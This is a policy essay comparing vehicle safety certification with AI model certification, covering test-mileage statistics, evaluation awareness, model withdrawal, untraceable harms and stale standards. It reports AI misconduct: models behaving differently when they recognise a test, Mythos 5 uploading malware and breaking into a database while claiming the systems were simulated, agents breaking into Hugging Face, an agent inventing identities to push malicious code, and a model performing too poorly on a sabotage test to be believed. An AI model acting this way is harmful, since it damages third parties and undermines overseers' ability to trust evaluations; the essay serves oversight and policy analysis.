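The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p, the death rate per mile, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and n, the number of miles that must be driven without a death, is about 275 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise it to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

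Testing a safety claim about injuries takes far fewer miles than testing one about deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires about 4 million miles without an injury. This is why Waymo's researchers could draw conclusions about injuries from 56.7 million miles but still have little evidence about deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covers 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. Developers can now gather this evidence, but only because regulators let the cars carry passengers before it existed.

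The formula also assumes that the cars, the roads and the software stay the same throughout. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor agrees with Koopman that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that would lack support even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic under real ones. The contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already justify by other means.

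A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety for AI catastrophes. If a government would tolerate one catastrophe per 1,000 developer-years (a developer-year is one developer running its frontier models for one year), then p is 0.001, and developers would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show that they met the target. Five developers with three clean years each have 15. By the same formula, that record rules out only rates above about 18 percent a year for each developer, so it is compatible with almost one catastrophe a year across the five companies.

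Measuring catastrophes per conversation instead of per year does not help. A service that handles a billion conversations a day needs only three days without a catastrophe to show, with 95 percent confidence, that catastrophes occur in fewer than one conversation per billion. But at that volume, a rate of one per billion would mean a catastrophe every day on average. A rate per mile is meaningful for cars because a human would otherwise have driven the same mile. A catastrophe that kills thousands has no comparable human baseline, so the relevant measure is the total number of catastrophes.

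The best reply is that developers can measure less serious events, as Waymo does with injuries. Anthropic went on to search roughly 481 million transcripts of what its models did in testing and training, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. That is useful evidence about how often such break-ins happen. But whereas road statistics have long shown about 70 reported injuries for each death, nobody knows how many break-ins of this kind to expect for each catastrophe.

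A developer that attests to its level of risk therefore has to rely on judgement. In a September 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing), Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The change seems sensible, but outsiders cannot recalculate the assessment as they can the figure of 275 million miles.

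### Tests that a model can recognise

A brake works the same way on a test track as on a street. Volkswagen's engineers had to program its diesel engines to behave differently under test, but AI models have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish evaluations from real use. Twelve models read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure the model. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI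 and Google. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 where the model was acting as an agent.

These figures measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, on the untested assumption that the model answers honestly. The real conversations they used came from public collections, which may differ from a developer's traffic.

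It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic identified four patterns in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, suppressed each in turn, and reran its behavioural audits. Suppressing one pattern, which separated "testing" from "conversation", moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects, as did suppressing random patterns as a control. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspicion of a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case a real attempt at misuse would also trigger that suspicion.

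Other experiments have produced different results on how much a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by inserting or removing such reasoning. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with open-weight models and found small effects at most. Both results may be right, since the experiments covered different models and behaviours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a third experiment, in which Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it acted during a test as it did with real users. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internals to use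 this remedy.

Some evaluators already decline to draw conclusions when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of Opus 4.6. But the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence either way. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the same reason (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests placed the model in scenarios where it could commit blackmail or attempt a murder, and Anthropic did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

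Counting such remarks can also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for each of two earlier Claude models. Yet when asked which of two conversations was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 and 72 percent for the earlier models. An auditor who only read the transcripts would have concluded that the models were getting worse at recognizing evaluations.

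More realistic tests may keep models from recognising that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is the strongest evidence that behavioural tests can remain valid, but the comparison has to be repeated for each new model because models keep getting better at telling tests from real use.

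A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, rated the model's behaviour as better than that of other developers' models, but noted that it sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goal. In one of the four cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

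Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with a mix of real and simulated cues and no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may be a poor guide to how they would act on the real internet.

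A developer can still use such tests to certify accurately what the model did in named scenarios and how reliably it recognised them as tests, which Li and colleagues want evaluators to report together. But the developer could not certify that the model will behave the same way with customers unless it also had evidence that recognising the tests did not change the model's behaviour.

### Withdrawing a model

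A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was shutting off both models for every customer, since it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Waymo, by contrast, took 18 days to send its cars the school-bus fix after deciding on it.

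The government issued the order under export control law, not a safety statute, and the letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the flaw minor. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process. Access returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The episode shows that a fast recall is technically easy. It also shows that a broad recall can harm customers, who lost the service for almost three weeks over a flaw whose seriousness the two sides disputed.

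Withdrawing a model does not repair it. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so a rule that required withdrawal after each one would keep every model off the market. A regulator would need to decide how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawal, much as NHTSA has to decide when a risk is unreasonable.

Recalls do not work once a developer has published a model's weights. A carmaker can look up the owners of the cars it has sold, and the state can refuse to register an unrepaired vehicle. Nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model, and those people can run it on their own machines, remove its safeguards by further training and pass on copies. The developer may issue a better version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one have no reason to switch. For these models, a check before publication has to provide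 the protection that recalls provide for cars. The same applies to any model whose weights might be stolen.

Harm can also occur before release, and an approval required only at release would come too late to prevent it. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in its own testing, one of them with a research model used only internally. OpenAI's agents were also being evaluated when they broke into Hugging Face. Similarly, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg long before Uber had a product to certify. A state can supervise vehicle testing by requiring permits, as California already did at the time and Arizona did not. But anyone can see a test car on a public street, whereas Kierans and colleagues warn that AI developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, with broad permissions, without regulators knowing.

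### Which harms leave an independent trace

Regulators caught Cruise's omission because someone outside the company had the facts. A crash leaves a police report, a hospital record, an insurance claim and often a bystander's video, none of which the company controls. AI harms vary much more in the outside evidence they leave.

| Harm | Who outside the company may have a record | What the record may not show |
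|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Police, hospital, insurer, witnesses | Why the software acted as it did |
| An AI agent breaks into another company | That company, if it checks its logs | That the intruder was an AI, and whose |
| A criminal uses a model for fraud | The victim, the bank, perhaps the police | That the criminal used a model at all |
| A model helps someone plan an attack that never happens | Usually nobody | Everything |
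| An agent weakens its developer's own monitoring | Nobody | Everything |

Break-ins are the most promising case for the vehicle comparison, but even then victims don't reliably notice the traces. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of the three organisations Anthropic's models entered in the first incidents it disclosed had not noticed. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer spotted the code and refused it, according to Out-Law. That maintainer could have contradicted a false report. Somebody had to read the code before accepting it, whereas nobody has to read the server logs that might reveal a break-in.

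When an incident leaves no trace outside the developer, nobody finds out until the developer notices it. Being able to withdraw a model in an evening is of little use before then. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found its first three incidents the next day, the earliest dating from April 2026. It notified the organisations on 27 July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. OpenAI's staff also did not notice for weeks what their models had done that spring, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

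Developers hold better records than carmakers in one respect. A transcript can contain every action an agent took and much of its written reasoning. Researchers can also restart the model from any point, change the evidence and see what it does, which nobody can do with a human driver. Outsiders can use these records if the company lets them in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts how two people from METR, an evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to study the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and before publishing that study, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the worst.

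The records still belong to the company, and there are too many for people to read. Anthropic used automated searches and found that one of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the tool accepted the model's written claim that the systems were simulated. An auditor who relies on such a tool could miss similar incidents. A vehicle manufacturer's false report can be checked against records made by people outside the company, but for most AI harms the auditor has to search the developer's own records and needs some way to check that the developer has handed over all of them.

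### Standards that wear out

NHTSA took nineteen years to write its safety standard for electric vehicles. Slow rulemaking is tolerable for brakes because a stop within 70 metres means the same thing now as in 1995, and a braking standard has succeeded if every car on the market passes it.

Unlike in a vehicle safety test, a low score in a test of dangerous AI abilities offers some reassurance. Once most models score highly, evaluators can no longer use the test to distinguish a worrying model from a very worrying one. In February 2026, Anthropic said two of its tests of AI research ability were close to that point, with even the weakest version of Opus 4.6 doing quite well. Anthropic also lost confidence in a test of whether the model could plan rare, hard-to-detect sabotage, because the model performed too poorly for the result to be believable, and the company had no replacement ready.

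Even the method of measuring how well models recognise tests can go out of date. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well on one OpenAI model and used them on every other model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, some models scored up to 0.08 higher. A regulator that had written the five questions from 2025 into a standard would now be underestimating how well some models recognise tests.

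AI rules can change faster than vehicle rules without being unfair to developers. Owens pointed out that carmakers need to know the requirements years before they build a vehicle, whereas AI developers update their models almost weekly and could adapt to a new test within months. An agency could therefore replace its tests every year, if Congress allowed it to skip a full rulemaking each time.

A carmaker can certify its own brakes because NHTSA publishes the test, down to the force on the pedal, and designing brakes to pass it generally makes them better. If an agency published its test questions for AI models, however, developers could train on them, and a good score would show little beyond performance on those questions. If the agency kept the questions secret, the results would be more informative, but a developer could not run the test itself and so could not honestly certify that its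 model would pass.
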